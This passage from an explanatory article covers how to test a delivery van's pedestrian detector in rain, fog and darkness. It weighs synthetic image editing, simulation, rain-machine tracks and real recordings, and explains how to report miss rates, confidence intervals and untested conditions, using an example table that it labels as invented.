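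The van's testers could use this method to find the light level at which their detector fails. They would need raw images from the van's camera, because most public datasets contain processed images. Darkening a daytime image does not add the light of street lamps or headlights, so the method suits an unlit road better than a busy shopping street.

Artificial fog also needs more than a convincing look. In the study by Mohamed and Huang, people preferred the new artificial fog to an older version in 93% of 440 comparisons. But with the usual settings, detectors trained on this fog and then on real fog did worse on real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone. When the learning rate in the second stage was ten times higher, they did better instead, by up to 1.2 points. These results are about training, but they suggest that the detectors had learned features of artificial fog that real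 fog lacks.

### Generative editing

An image model can also turn a dry day into a rainy night from a written instruction. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares edits of 40 clear ACDC images by four such models and two older rule-based programs. Three vision-language models judged whether each result looked real and kept the scene intact. They accepted 94.8% of results from the best image model and 26.3% from the better rule-based program.

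The remaining errors could distort a pedestrian test. About two-thirds of the best model's rejections, or roughly 3.5% of all verdicts, were only for changes to the content of the scene. If a third of those changes removed or moved a pedestrian, more than 1% of the old boxes would be wrong, and the test would count each as a miss. Testers could then never show a miss rate below 1%, however good the detector, so someone has to compare every edited image with its original. The study also contains no detector scores, so it shows how other models judged the images but not whether a detector fails on the same people.

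Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) did use detectors in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They extended a test set by turning daytime images from BDD100K into night images, and left the detectors unchanged. The extended set better distinguished detectors that had trained on night images from those that had not. General image models with handwritten instructions did very poorly at this, so the group tuned a smaller model on real day and night images from the same dataset. The method therefore needs real images of the missing condition, but they don't need labelled boxes. For the van, a few hundred unlabelled photographs of rainy nights might be enough to try it.

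*SceneCrafter* (2025) reports that an existing detector rarely missed objects in generated driving images. *AutoAWG* (2026) reports that detector scores on its generated video stay closer to those on the original video than scores on an earlier generator's video do. These results show that the objects survive the editing. But real rain lowers a detector's score, so a generated rainy version that hardly changes the score may be too easy. Scores on generated rain should therefore be compared with scores on real rain.

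### Simulation

A simulator can render the same crossing dry, wet and dark, with the same people on it. *FogDrive* points out that real fog usually comes without a clear version of the same scene. It is uncertain whether simulator results match those on real roads. In the South Korean comparison, detectors lost about half their score on rendered scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of their 235 studies report more than one kind of measure, such as both perception and driving behaviour, and even those don't necessarily show that a visual difference changed a test's outcome.

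Adding rain to a reconstruction of a real street may come closer. *GSRAIN* (2026) does this for rain of up to 13 millimetres an hour. Vehicle detection results differ little between the reconstructed and original scenes, and the detector's confidence falls as the rain gets heavier. When another car cut in during simulated driving, the tested car crashed in rain of 8.5 and 12 millimetres an hour. The similar detection results support the reconstruction, but they do not show that real rain of 12 millimetres an hour would have the same effect.

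The detector that performs best on simulated or generated images may not perform best on real ones. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared real and synthetic test sets of drone images, and the same detector came first on both in one of two cases.

### Recording the missing streets

Footage recorded on real roads is certain to be realistic, and the van's team needs much less of it for testing than for training. Suppose an hour of urban driving on a rainy night yields 20 separate scenes with a suitable pedestrian. The missing 460 cases then take 23 hours. If it rains 11% of the time, the world average, a crew that drives for four hours every evening gets about 26 minutes of rain an evening and finishes in about 52 evenings. It could finish sooner by using the forecast to choose when to drive. Annotators have only 460 images to label, and the images come from the van's own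 camera.

Heavy rain may not fall at all during those weeks. Test tracks with rain machines can supply it on demand, and the Jtown facility in Japan also has fog, artificial sunlight and street lighting. But the setting on the machine can be far from the rain that falls. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at a German facility:

| Setting (mm per hour) | Measured (mm per hour) |
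|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 31.2 |

If the van's ODD allows rain up to 25 millimetres an hour, a test at that setting would stop well short of the limit. Rain also varies within a few metres, because it is densest below the nozzles. Xia and colleagues measured 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and chose the paths with the steadiest intensity and the drops most like natural rain. The van's testers should do the same and report the rain measured along the path rather than the setting.

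Recording on the street is the best choice for the two rainy night cells. The artificial methods are more useful beforehand, to find out which light level or wet surface causes trouble and where to send the crew.

### Reporting what the test covered

The result of each cell needs its own line, with the number of cases and the source of the data. This is part of such a report, with invented results, before the crew has recorded anything:

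| Cell | Data | Cases | Missed | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry night, dense traffic | Zenseact | 400 | 60 | 15% (12–19%) |
| Rainy night, dense traffic | Zenseact | 80 | 20 | 25% (17–36%) |
| Rainy night, light traffic | Zenseact | 60 | 9 | 15% (8–26%) |
| Rainy night, dense traffic | artificial rain on dry night images | 400 | 72 | 18% (15–22%) |
| Rain above 25 mm per hour | none | 0 | – | not tested |

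The intervals for the two real rainy night cells overlap widely, so the testers cannot conclude that dense traffic makes detection harder. The artificial images are on a separate line because pooling them with the real ones would give a miss rate of 19% and a narrow interval that the 80 real cases do not justify.

A total over all cells should show the effect of the untested ones. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in the tested cells, which contain 96% of the pedestrians the van will meet. It could miss none or all of the 4% in the untested cells, so its overall miss rate is between 9.6% and 13.6%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the untested cells would give 10%, which assumes that they are no harder than the rest.

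The report should also give the confidence limit and the number of false alarms per image, because a detector can find more people just by using a lower limit. Taylor and colleagues used clear-day images from BDD100K to set a limit at which the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same limit, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate limits for the night images brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a van to drive with. The testers should choose the limit using different images from the ones they score, or the miss rate will look better than it is.

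Finally, another team should be able to repeat the count, which requires the dataset version, the list of frames, the bin boundaries, the smallest pedestrian scored, and the results of the hand check on the weather tags.

### Signs that the test data were inadequate

Someone who reads another company's test report can look for these signs:

- It gives one score for the whole dataset, or ticks for the conditions instead of numbers.
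- It counts frames but not scenes or drives. A hundred thousand frames may come from a dozen evenings.
- It covers rain and night, but not rain at night.
- It claims a miss rate below 1% from fewer than 300 independent cases.
- The rainy images come from one dataset and the dry ones from another.
- The detector's developers trained on the same dataset, or the report doesn't say.
- The weather labels come from a publisher or a model, and nobody checked a sample.
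- Artificial images make up part of a cell, without a comparison with real ones.
- Miss rates appear without false alarms, or the confidence limit changes between conditions without explanation.
- The ODD includes conditions that the results never mention.
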